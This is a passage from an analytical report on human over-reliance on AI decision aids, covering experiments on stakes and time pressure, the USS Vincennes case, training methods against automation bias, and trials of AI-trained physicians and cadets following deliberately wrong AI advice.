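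In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) varied the stakes by changing both the bonus and the description of the disease that participants had to diagnose. Online participants looked for an invented bone disease in X-ray-like images of creatures made of blocks. They judged 40 images alone, then judged them again in a different order with AI recommendations, 12 of which were wrong. About half the participants read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The others read that it was life-threatening and needed invasive treatment, and that they could earn £4.50 but would start to lose it if their accuracy fell below 90 per cent. Everyone received £4.50 in the end.

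The raised-stakes group took longer over each diagnosis made with AI but was no more accurate. They were wrong significantly more often when the AI was wrong. Their median correct-hold rate was 0.33, against 0.42 in the low-stakes group (p = 0.054). Their correct-switch rate was 0.67, against 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.51). People who took longer were more likely to keep a correct answer in the low-stakes group, but not in the raised-stakes group.

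This evidence is suggestive but far from firm. Only 52 people remained in the analysis, each person's correct-hold rate is based on at most 12 images, and the main difference in that rate falls just short of statistical significance. The link with decision time is also hard to interpret, because people take longer over cases they find difficult. More fundamentally, it is unclear how far the story and the money changed what participants felt was at stake, since both groups gave the importance of the diagnosis a median rating of five out of five.

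Johnson suggests that people who couldn't verify their own judgement may have deferred to the AI to share responsibility for the outcome. That would fit the Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred risk-assessment tools for their own protection. Haduong and Smith also cite a 2023 survey by Gazit and colleagues, which found that the pressure of responsibility led business managers to rely on AI less appropriately. However, the managers only described what they would do.

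### Why more time can mean more reliance

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were more likely to follow an AI's suggestion when they had longer to consider it. This is the opposite of what one would expect if haste makes people defer to AI. Participants did spatial-reasoning and counting tasks, answering first on their own and again after seeing the AI's suggestion, and the researchers varied the time available at each stage. The effect of having longer for the first answer depended on the task, and participants tended to stay with their first answers.

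Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, offer a way to reconcile this with other research. They compare it with an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which participants saw an AI prediction at the start of the task and extra time helped them move away from incorrect predictions. In both experiments, people needed time to change their minds, and those who were short of time stayed closer to whatever had come first, which was their own answer in one case and the AI's prediction in the other.

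The pathology experiment fits this account, even though its participants first gave their own estimates. They did so two weeks before the second round, when they could see the AI's figure while they examined the image, so in practice the advice came first. That could explain why the countdown increased their reliance on the AI and reduced the influence of their earlier mistakes.

Shaw and Nave's participants, by contrast, had to ask for the advice. Typing a question and reading the reply used up part of the 30 seconds, which may have roughly offset their wish to save effort by relying on the AI.

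When Haduong and Smith's participants had to answer within 30 seconds to earn the bonus and saw explanations written by ChatGPT, they became worse at judging when to rely on the AI. Their correct-switch and correct-hold rates both fell significantly. This does not fit the expected pattern. They answered before they saw the advice, so hurrying should have made them stick to their first answers, lowering the correct-switch rate but raising the correct-hold rate. They took about 20 seconds per review, compared with about 30 when there was no limit, so they rushed more than the limit required. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) also reports a marginal increase in over-reliance under time pressure when the advice came after a first answer.

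People's tendency to stick with whatever came first therefore explains some results well, but it does not always hold. It is still a reason to treat the order in which people see advice as part of their working conditions, because the same deadline may push them towards the AI or away from it depending on that order.

AI advice can still help professionals who have little time. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 surgeons, physicians and advanced practice providers a limited time to decide whether simulated patients with traumatic injuries needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The clinicians were more likely to decide correctly with AI information and recommendations than with no AI support, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. Because all of them had limited time, the experiment could not show whether the time limit changed how much they relied on the AI.

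### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Navy's formal investigation (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, only partly supports Kahn and colleagues' account that the crew rejected a correct identification. The ship's recordings show that the system accurately tracked the aircraft, which was climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a code in a mode that airliners use. But the system did not label it an airliner, so the crew had to identify it from these data.

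One operator reported a brief signal that he associated with Iranian F-14s. A crew member then reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although recordings show it was still climbing. The investigators concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. They used the term "scenario fulfillment" for the way the crew member made the evidence fit the attack he expected.

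All four kinds of pressure were present. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The gun battle took up much of his attention, so he relied on what his team told him. Everyone on board knew that failing to fire at a real attacker could get crew members killed, because an Iraqi missile attack had killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark the year before.

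The case is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion, since the crew did not reject a recommendation. It is better evidence that people under stress can misread correct data once they have settled on an interpretation. But a single disaster cannot show how much of the error stress caused. The large screens in the ship's combat information centre did not show the aircraft's altitude, so crew members had to read it from smaller displays. A calm crew might have misread those too, though it would have had more time to notice the mistake.

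### What laboratory pressure cannot reproduce

Participants in these experiments sat alone with a screen, whereas the captain of the Vincennes received most of his information through other people. Experiments on individual reliance therefore don't capture two problems that arise in teams. One person's mistaken reading can reach the decision-maker as an established fact, and a junior member who sees the correct figure may hesitate to contradict a senior one.

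A countdown also poorly reproduces the time pressure of a busy day. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists' deadlines come from the number of samples waiting, not from a timer on each image. A pathologist with a long queue can spend longer on a difficult sample and hurry through the easy ones, which the countdown prevented. They add that sleep, emotional state and relations with colleagues affect stress in daily practice. Short sessions do not capture the fatigue that builds up over a night shift or over weeks of fast-paced military targeting.

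Most of these experiments also used an unrealistic mix of good and bad advice. The systems gave wrong or badly inaccurate advice in about 30 to 50 per cent of cases, because researchers need plenty of errors to study. Staff who use a system that is nearly always right have less reason to stay alert, so pressure might affect them more. It might also affect them less, if they had stopped checking the advice long before the pressure began.

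Above all, researchers cannot ethically make participants responsible for a real death. Losing 80 cents or a £4.50 bonus differs in kind from harming a patient, which can bring an inquiry, a lawsuit or the end of a career. Stress exposure training, in which people practise under realistic noise, danger and time limits, comes closer to real conditions, but trainees still know that nobody will die if they make a mistake.

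## How staff are trained to judge AI advice

The training view treats judging AI advice as a skill, and trainers can try to teach it in five ways.

| Method | What trainees do | Skill it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Learn what the system does, how often it is right and where it fails | Knowledge of the system's limits |
| Warning about automation bias | Learn which errors people make with automated advice, and why | The habit of checking |
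| Practice with failures and feedback | Work with a system that sometimes errs, then find out what was right | Telling good advice from bad |
| Stress exposure training | Learn about stress, practise in calm conditions, then practise as stress rises | Composure under load |
| Team training | Practise checking each other's information and objecting aloud | Willingness to challenge a system or a colleague |

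The experiments that best isolate one of these methods predate LLMs and were run on students operating simulated machinery. They are still useful because participants could always check the automated advice against reliable instruments, so anyone who followed wrong advice could have found out that it was wrong.

### Instruction on how the system works and fails

A course on judging AI advice would start with what the system predicts, which data it uses, and how often it has been wrong on the organisation's own cases. It would then cover the kinds of case the system handles badly and where staff can find independent evidence for each. Trainees would finish by sorting new cases into those they would check closely and those they would not, because someone can recite a limitation and still fail to recognise a case where it applies.

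Training might cover, for example, the weaknesses of systems that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which infection damages the organs. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* that such systems can do worse on patient groups unlike those in their training data. They can also get worse when a hospital changes its record-keeping or monitoring equipment. Staff need this information in a form they can use at the bedside, such as a list of the patient groups in their own hospital for which the system has missed sepsis.

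Telling staff in general terms that a system is fallible achieves little. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could miss events or give wrong directives, and that their gauges and map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed 3.92 of them on average.

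These students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that about 82 per cent of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94 per cent. They still followed most of its wrong directives.

More specific instruction might work better. Skitka could not test this in her experiment because she spread the failures evenly across the kinds of event, so students had no pattern to learn.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a case in a web application. They ranked the possible diagnoses before and after consulting a chatbot. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using it, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. Students who had done worst on their own improved the most.

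The exercise had no comparison group, so it cannot show how much the lecture helped, if at all. Some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the case a second time, and students with the weakest first answers had the most room to improve.

In the study by Hayden and colleagues, students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy got worse both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy did not change. The researchers suggest that the students therefore could not reliably tell helpful influence from harmful, but this reads too much into the ratings. The students rated how much the AI had influenced them, and it probably had influenced both those who improved and those who got worse. To find out whether students could tell good influence from bad, the researchers would have had to ask them whether the AI had helped.

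Controlled experiments from 2025 and 2026 that isolate the effect of training people to judge AI advice are hard to find. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) randomised 111 medical students and included a control group, but it varied the AI's explanations, not the training. Misleading explanations made the students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* was a randomised trial in which all the physicians had had AI training, so it can show how wrong advice affects trained people but not whether the training helped.

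### Warnings about automation bias

Instructors warn trainees about their own weaknesses as well as the system's, explaining that people tend to rely too much on automated aids. To prevent commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, trainees learn to compare every recommendation with independent evidence. To prevent omission errors, in which people miss a problem the system didn't flag, they learn to keep checking the underlying data when the system gives no alert.

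Skitka tested such a warning on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs on the same flying task with the same kind of aid. One group was told that they could check the aid's directives against the instruments, and a second group was told that they had to. A third group also had to check every directive, and was first taught about automation bias and its two kinds of error. As before, the aid gave six wrong directives and failed to announce six events.

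| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check | 3.84 |
| You must check | 3.31 |
| You must check, and here is why people fail to | 2.59 |

The group that was told about automation bias made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the other two groups. One of those groups had received the same instruction to check, so the difference between the two seems to come from the explanation of automation bias. Neither the instruction alone nor the word "Verify", which half the participants saw beside every directive, clearly reduced these errors.

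No form of instruction significantly reduced omission errors, and participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (2000), reports the same difference between the two kinds of error. One plausible reason is that seeing a wrong directive on the screen reminds people of the warning, whereas nothing prompts them to look for an unannounced event, so they would have to keep checking out of habit.

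The warned students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives, compared with 64 per cent for those who were told only that they could check. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This result fits that conclusion if "prevent" means eliminate, but avoiding a third of commission errors would be worth a few minutes of teaching.

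The published results leave out how often the warned students ignored correct directives, so it is unclear whether the warning was worthwhile overall. The students were also tested right after the warning, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts.

### Practice with failures and feedback

Trainees can also learn about the system's failures by experiencing them in practice. They work with the system or a simulation of it, and the trainer arranges for it to make errors without saying when. After each case or block of cases, trainees find out the right answer and whether the system gave it. The trainer then goes over the evidence that would have exposed the error.

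*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared this with simply telling people that failures happen. Engineering students supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, an automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students first spent four hours learning to find and manage faults without the aid. On another day they all learned to use it, with a warning that it could fail and that they should cross-check it.

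During training, the aid handled all ten faults correctly for one group. For the other, it missed two, and the experimenter told participants every 20 minutes how many faults they had detected. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which it raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

| | Told about failures | Met missed alarms in training |
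|---|---|---|
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |

The group that had experienced missed alarms in training also checked the system's readings more often when everything seemed normal, making 19 requests for information per minute compared with 14 for the others. By the second missed alarm, there was almost no difference between the groups, apparently because the others had learned the same lesson from the first. Outside a laboratory, that first missed alarm could mean a patient isn't treated in time, so there is a strong case for teaching the lesson in training.

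The training did not help against wrong diagnoses. About three quarters of participants ordered the wrong repair at the fourteenth fault, with little difference between the two groups. Most of them had checked only some of the relevant readings, but about a fifth had looked at every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues call this strong automation bias. These participants needed practice in drawing a conclusion from conflicting evidence and acting on it.

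An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper, which Bahner and colleagues summarise, reversed this arrangement by having the aid give wrong diagnoses in training. Participants who saw these errors went on to check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that failures might occur. But they did not watch the system any more closely when the aid raised no alarm. People evidently learn to doubt the particular function they have seen fail. Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every main function. For a system that both raises alarms and recommends treatment, training should therefore include missed alarms as well as wrong recommendations.

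Only 23 people remained in the analysis of missed alarms, so the percentages are based on about a dozen people in each group. The difference at the first missed alarm is still large enough to take seriously (p < 0.01). The finding that commission errors did not change is weaker, because each participant faced only one wrong diagnosis.

The experiments on failures do not show how much the feedback adds, since participants who met failures also got feedback on them. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, come closer to isolating the effect of feedback. They had 80 students sort pictures of products into intact and faulty with an automated aid. The aid's cues were right 90 per cent of the time for half the students, which was better than the students managed alone, and 70 per cent of the time for the rest, which was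 worse. Everyone practised with the aid for 80 trials and learned after each one whether their decision was right. Only half the students continued to get this feedback in the next 200 trials.

Students with the good aid used it too little, but those who kept getting feedback after practice used it more and performed better. Students with the poor aid used it too much, and feedback did not correct this, although over-reliance is the error that most training on AI advice sets out to prevent. Students who stopped getting feedback after practice did not make full use of the good aid, even after 80 trials with an answer after each one, which suggests a limit to training.

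### Whether seeing failures teaches blanket distrust

Practising with failures may lead people to distrust everything the system tells them, and this concern has some basis. According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, some researchers saw clinicians' trust fall sharply after an AI error, even though the system was performing as well as expected. Bahner and colleagues cite older work in which a single failure greatly reduced trust in automation, and a 1996 study by Muir and Moray in which distrust of one function spread to others.

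Bahner and colleagues' own results suggest otherwise. Participants who had met missed alarms doubted the alarm, but they checked the aid's diagnoses as much as the others did, looking at about 60 per cent of the relevant readings. However, people can check a diagnosis without rejecting it, and Bahner and colleagues did not report how often each group accepted correct diagnoses. Wiczorek and Meyer's results are indirectly reassuring, because students with the good aid saw it fail about one time in ten and still used it more when they got feedback. Shaw and Nave's participants, who had both feedback and rewards, accepted more good advice and rejected more bad advice.

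None of these experiments compared correct-switch rates before and after practice with failures, so the objection remains open. It is also possible to get blanket distrust from an ordinary piece of arithmetic, without any emotional reaction to failure. Suppose a doctor is right in 80 per cent of yes-or-no cases and the system in 95 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases they will disagree 23 times:

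- The system alone is right in 0.95 × 0.20 × 100 = 19 cases.
- The doctor alone is right in 0.05 × 0.80 × 100 = 4 cases.

The system is therefore right in 19 of 23 disagreements, or 83 per cent, and a doctor with no other evidence should switch to its answer. If a trainer makes 40 per cent of the advice wrong to give trainees plenty of practice in catching errors, the system alone is right in 0.60 × 0.20 × 100 = 12 cases and the doctor alone in 0.40 × 0.80 × 100 = 32. The system is then right in only 27 per cent of disagreements during training, and the same doctor should keep their own answer.

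Trainees who learn from this course how often to follow the AI's advice will follow it too rarely on the ward, where errors are less common. Trainers can make this mistake less likely by telling trainees that the error rate has been raised, and by finishing with cases in which the advice is wrong about as often as in daily work. Learning which evidence exposes an error will help trainees even when errors are rare. The course should also include cases that trainees usually get wrong and the system gets right, so that they can discover what they lose by refusing to switch to its answer.

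### Stress exposure training

The US Navy set up its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme after the Vincennes disaster to learn how to help crews make good decisions when information is unclear and time is short. Its researchers worked on displays as well as training, so the Navy did not treat the disaster only as a failure of skill.

One product of the programme was stress exposure training, which has three phases. Trainees first learn how stress feels and how it affects attention and judgement, so that a racing heart or narrowing focus does not surprise them. They then practise skills in calm conditions and get feedback on them, such as controlling their breathing, deciding which task to drop, and going back to the original data before they act. Finally, they use those skills in simulations where the noise, time pressure and number of tasks increase gradually, because people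 who start at full intensity may be too overwhelmed to practise anything.

The evidence for the general method is fairly good. Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996) pooled 37 studies of stress inoculation training, the clinical technique the method draws on, and found that trainees were less anxious and performed better under stress. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001) found that the benefits of stress training carried over to a new source of stress and a new task. This carryover matters for emergency work because trainers cannot rehearse every situation.

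The research on stress exposure training measured anxiety and task performance, not how well people told good advice from bad. Someone who stays calm should have more attention left for checking the system, but calm people can still defer to it. The students in Skitka's experiments were in no danger and still followed wrong directives. Stress exposure training therefore seems more likely to protect people's existing skill at judging advice than to teach it.

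### Team training in challenging and cross-checking

Adding a second person does not by itself protect against automation bias. In Skitka's experiment, pairs made as many commission and omission errors as people working alone. The student acting as co-pilot knew that both members of the pair were responsible for watching the instruments, but also had multiplication problems to do, much as a real co-pilot has other duties. Skitka also reports that a NASA simulator study found automation bias in two-pilot crews, although it included no pilots working alone for comparison.

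Part of the explanation may be that people do less when they share a task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people had to spot brief flashes on a screen, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. An automated aid can have a similar effect. In Skitka's study of students working alone, those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more commission errors (r = 0.66).

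The pairs had no training in how to work together, so their results are not evidence against team training. The airlines' version, crew resource management, teaches crews to share information, speak up about possible errors and use everyone's knowledge, whatever their rank. Chris Johnson's lecture notes, *Human Error and Group Work*, quote research in which the captains of crews that made fewer errors stated more of their plans aloud and asked for more information. This is a correlation, and good captains may do both for other reasons, but it suggests two habits that teams could practise.

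In one possible exercise, one team member reads the original data without seeing the AI system's recommendation and commits to a view. Another then reads out the recommendation. If the two conflict, the first person says so and cites the relevant figure, for example, "The system has him as low risk, but his lactate is 4.5." The person in charge has to answer that point before deciding. The members then change roles, so that junior staff practise objecting and senior staff practise being contradicted. In some rounds the system should be right and the objector wrong, because a team that rewards every objection will end up rejecting good advice.

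Keeping the recommendation from one member addresses a weakness in the experiment with pairs, where both people could see the aid and so were not independent checks on its advice. The exercise is also meant to prevent failures like the uncorrected altitude report on the Vincennes.

### A sample training session

Suppose six emergency department doctors and nurses are about to start using a system that raises sepsis alerts and recommends treatment. The session below would take about four hours and use past cases with known outcomes. "Tested with AI" means researchers have tried the step with people using a current AI system, and "borrowed" means the support comes from older research.

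| Step | What happens | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Own answer first (20 minutes) | Trainees judge eight cases alone and record how sure they are. They then see the system's advice and answer again. | Tested with AI, on medical students, without a comparison group |
| 2. Instruction (30 minutes) | They learn how often the system has missed sepsis or raised false alarms in their department, and for which patients. They sort ten short case descriptions by how closely they would check each one. | Lecture tested with AI, without a comparison group; sorting exercise untested |
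| 3. Warning (10 minutes) | The instructor explains commission and omission errors, with an example of each from step 1 if there is one. | Borrowed from older automation research |
| 4. Practice with failures (60 minutes) | They work through 24 cases. The system misses four patients with sepsis and recommends the wrong treatment for four others. | Borrowed from older automation research |
| 5. Feedback (during step 4) | After each case they learn the right answer, whether the system gave it, and which evidence would have settled the matter. | Feedback on answers tested with AI, but only together with a cash reward; review of the evidence untested |
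| 6. Rising pressure (45 minutes) | They handle similar cases with a time limit, then with telephone calls and new arrivals as well. | Borrowed from older research on stress; untested with AI advice |
| 7. Challenge (30 minutes) | In threes, they practise raising and answering objections, with one person unable to see the recommendation. | Untested |
| 8. Realistic run and discussion (45 minutes) | They judge 20 new cases in which the advice is wrong about as often as in daily work, then discuss every case where they and the system disagreed. | Untested |

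Nguyen and colleagues also recommend simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice for sepsis care, based on expert opinion rather than a trial. Because of Bahner and colleagues' findings, Step 4 also includes patients the system fails to flag. If trainees saw only wrong recommendations, they might still trust the system when it raises no alert.

The 16 cases in step 4 where the system is right need as much care as the eight where it is wrong. Several should be cases that the department's staff have misjudged, so that trainees sometimes have a good reason to give up their first answer. The instructor should tell trainees that the system will fail far more often in this step than on the ward.

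Steps 4 to 8 follow the order of stress exposure training, in which people learn a skill in calm conditions before they use it under pressure. Step 8 will deliberately contain few errors, perhaps only one, so that trainees can practise staying alert when the system is nearly always right. The earlier steps cannot give them this practice. Step 8 does not work as an exam, because one error is too few to judge who is good at catching errors.

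A department could test whether the session works by randomly assigning half the staff to attend it and the other half to spend the same four hours on ordinary sepsis teaching. Some weeks later, both groups would judge new cases, with enough good and bad advice to compare their correct-switch and correct-hold rates. If the department can spare only an hour in the meantime, the warning and a shortened round of practice with failures and feedback are the parts to keep, because they have the most direct experimental support.

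## Whether trained and experienced staff still follow wrong advice

Most experiments on training people to judge automated advice used students. Several recent studies instead tested how doctors, radiologists and officer cadets, who are closer to the people who will hold decision authority, responded to wrong advice. People with more skill at the task usually resisted it better. The effect of training in AI is much less clear, because the studies of trained staff had no comparable group without the training.

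### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as the usual reference sources. Half the physicians got the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

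Graders who did not know which group each physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports average scores of 84.9 per cent for the group given error-free advice and 73.3 per cent for the group whose advice included deliberate errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for the group whose advice included errors.

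These averages understate the harm of a wrong recommendation, because the second group had sound advice in half its cases. If that group did as well on those cases as the first group did, it averaged about 62 per cent on the cases with flawed advice, a drop of 23 points. The drop would be smaller if noticing an error made physicians doubt the sound advice too. But according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. If the errors did not affect the rest, the drop among those who consulted it would be about 33 points.

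Trained doctors can therefore be misled by wrong advice, even when they are free to ignore it. Those tested did not accept all of it, or they would have scored much lower on the flawed cases.

An earlier trial by the same group, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, tested whether an LLM helps trained doctors. Of the 58 physicians who completed the study, some could use the LLM alongside conventional resources, and the others had conventional resources only. The trial's registry entry describes these as anything except LLMs, such as PubMed or Google without its AI summaries. The physicians with the LLM scored 71.4 per cent and those without it 42.6 per cent, an adjusted difference of 27.5 percentage points. Both groups spent about the same time on each case.

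The LLM working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. According to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works, physicians outperformed the AI in 31 per cent of cases. Qazi said these cases involved warning signs and details of the patient's situation that the AI seemed to have missed. If that pattern holds up, a course could teach doctors to look for those features before deciding whether to accept the advice.

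### What an untrained group would have shown

All the physicians in both trials had the training, so neither trial measured its effect. The first compared trained doctors who had an LLM with trained doctors who did not. According to its abstract, the result underscores a "critical need for AI education", but untrained doctors might also have gained 27 points from the LLM. In that case, the course would have added nothing to the benefit of having the LLM.

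The second trial compared trained doctors who got error-free advice with trained doctors whose advice included deliberate errors. The first group scored about 85 and the second 73. To measure the effect of the course, the researchers would also have needed untrained doctors in both conditions. The table gives three hypothetical results for an untrained group and what each would have meant.

| Untrained, error-free advice | Untrained, seeded errors | Meaning |
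|---|---|---|
| 85 | 61 | Training halves the damage from wrong advice |
| 85 | 73 | Training makes no difference |
| 75 | 73 | Training makes doctors follow good and bad advice more |

The two groups' equal scores with seeded errors, shown in the last row, do not mean the course was harmless. If the untrained group averaged 75 on sound cases and 73 overall, it must have averaged 71 on the flawed ones, where the trained doctors averaged about 61. The course would then have raised scores by ten points where the AI was right and lowered them by ten where it was wrong.

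This is a realistic possibility, since the course taught physicians how to get useful answers from an LLM as well as how to question them. The course could still be worthwhile. With those numbers, trained doctors would do better overall whenever the AI was wrong in fewer than half of cases. But they would also be more likely to be misled by its mistakes, and a hospital would need to know that before relying on them to catch errors.

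Researchers could include an untrained group without denying anyone the course by randomly assigning half the physicians to take it before the test and the rest to take it afterwards. So far this group of researchers has not done so. In a later trial of warning cues, Sheikh and Alizai again enrolled only AI-trained physicians.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) sensibly treats a claim as only a "signal" to test further when the trial behind it lacks the comparison needed to support it. By that rule, the seeded-error trial is good evidence that wrong advice harms trained doctors' diagnoses, but it can't show whether the training reduced the harm.

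### Why an American trial cannot fill the gap

An earlier trial seems to provide the missing comparison. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of 50 American physicians access to GPT-4 without a course of this kind. More than half of the 50 had never used an LLM or used one less than once a month. Access made almost no difference to their scores, although GPT-4 alone scored far higher than the physicians.

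| | Goh and colleagues | Qazi and colleagues, first trial |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 50 in the United States | 58 in Pakistan |
| AI course | None | 20 hours |
| LLM | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Time for up to six cases | 60 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Score without the LLM | 74% (median) | 42.6% (mean) |
| Score with the LLM | 76% (median) | 71.4% (mean) |
| LLM alone | 92% (median) | About 83% (mean) |

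The trials with gains of 2 and 27 points differ mainly in how well doctors did without the LLM. The trained doctors started at 43 per cent, so they had far more to gain than the American doctors, who started at 74. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) comes close to crediting the course when it contrasts the American result with other work and suggests that LLM support may bring stronger benefits when doctors also get AI-literacy training. But the trained doctors did not reach higher scores with the LLM than the American doctors did.

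The American doctors also had room to improve, which gives some support to the training explanation. GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than the doctors who worked without it, but the doctors who had access to it scored only 2 points higher. In Pakistan, the LLM alone scored about 40 points higher than the doctors without it, and the doctors with it scored almost 29 points higher. Training is only one possible explanation, though, because doctors who find the cases hard have more reason to defer to the LLM, whether or not anyone has trained them. Closing most of the gap with the LLM is also not a sign of good judgement in itself, because a doctor who copied every answer would have closed all of it.

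The two Pakistani trials show how unreliable such comparisons are. Both tested trained physicians, used GPT-4o and allowed 75 minutes. Physicians who got GPT-4o's help without seeded errors scored 71.4 per cent in one trial and 84.9 per cent in the other. This 13.5-point gap is larger than the 11.6-point difference the seeded errors made. If two trials by one team can differ this much for reasons unrelated to training, we cannot work out the effect of training by comparing results across teams, countries and years.

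The seeded-error trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice made physicians perform worse than they would have alone. Their score of 73.3 is higher than the 42.6 that physicians scored without an LLM in the other trial, but comparing the two trials does not establish that half-wrong advice is better than none.

Goh and colleagues compared physicians in their trial by how often they used LLMs. Those who used them more than monthly gained 5 points from access to one, while those who used them less often lost half a point. Both estimates are so uncertain that the true effects could be the same, and frequent use doesn't necessarily teach physicians to judge a chatbot's advice.

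### Cadets and civilians

West Point cadets made fewer automation-bias errors than civilians on the same aircraft task, which Kahn and colleagues offer as initial evidence that education and training help. The civilian answers came from an earlier experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did the task in 2022. To make the groups comparable, Kahn and colleagues used only the 702 civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

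Cadets made automation-bias errors in 3.9 per cent of rounds (20 of 516) and civilians in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). All these rounds had an AI adviser and an aircraft clear enough to check against the guide. But the totals appear to include rounds in which the advice was right, when no such error was possible. If the advice was wrong in about half the rounds, cadets followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent.

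Kahn and colleagues got almost the same result from a regression that used only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, trust in AI, background in AI and accuracy in the practice rounds. It predicted error rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for civilians (15.0 to 21.3). These figures are better to quote because they describe what happens when the AI is wrong.

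The rates for rejecting correct advice were 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. These rates are little help in judging whether cadets were too reluctant to accept correct advice, because they probably include many people who were right from the start and had no reason to change their answers.

The difference between cadets and civilians in following wrong advice is probably real, but training is only one possible cause. The most obvious alternative is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. During practice, they got 77 per cent right and the civilians 52 per cent. There were only two possible answers, so the civilians did barely better than chance, even with no time limit, an unobscured aircraft and immediate feedback.

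Someone who is guessing has no good reason to stand by an answer when an adviser disagrees. If both groups' first answers in the real rounds were as accurate as in practice, cadets would have started with the right answer in about 199 of the 258 or so rounds with wrong advice and given it up in 20 (10 per cent). Civilians would have started with the right answer in about 414 of 796 rounds and given it up in 143 (35 per cent). On these rough figures, cadets were much better at keeping correct answers, but many of the answers that civilians gave up would have been lucky guesses. Giving up those guesses reflects a lack of skill with aircraft, which a course on AI would not fix.

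The difference between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice accuracy. But each person's practice score is based on only five aircraft, and almost one person in five would get at least four right by guessing. Adjusting for such a crude measure removes only part of the influence of skill.

Another result of the regression counts against the training explanation, though not strongly. After Kahn and colleagues controlled for which group a person belonged to, people with more background in AI were no less likely to follow wrong advice. If familiarity with AI protected the cadets, we would expect it to protect others too. But the knowledge part of the index is a two-question quiz, and a regression that looks for a steady rise or fall can miss other patterns. Horowitz and Kahn found one such pattern in the 2022 experiment, where people with a little knowledge of AI were the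 most prone to overtrust it.

Selection is harder to rule out. West Point chooses its students, and they have chosen a career in which they expect to use such systems. Among the cadets in the study, 72 per cent were men, compared with 43 per cent of the civilians, and 59 per cent studied science or engineering, compared with 36 per cent. The course director had invited 529 cadets, and 236 volunteered in return for a tiny amount of course credit. These volunteers may have been more diligent than their classmates, and were very probably more diligent than people answering a general survey. The civilians' practice scores suggest that some of them were hardly trying.

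Cadets also changed their answers less often after advice of any kind, in 14 per cent of rounds compared with 23 per cent for civilians. This could reflect confidence or stubbornness as easily as an ability to spot bad advice. The cadets responded more to advisers described as extensively tested. That is sensible in real life, but it could not help them catch errors in this experiment, because the researchers made advisers described as well tested wrong as often as those described as less tested.

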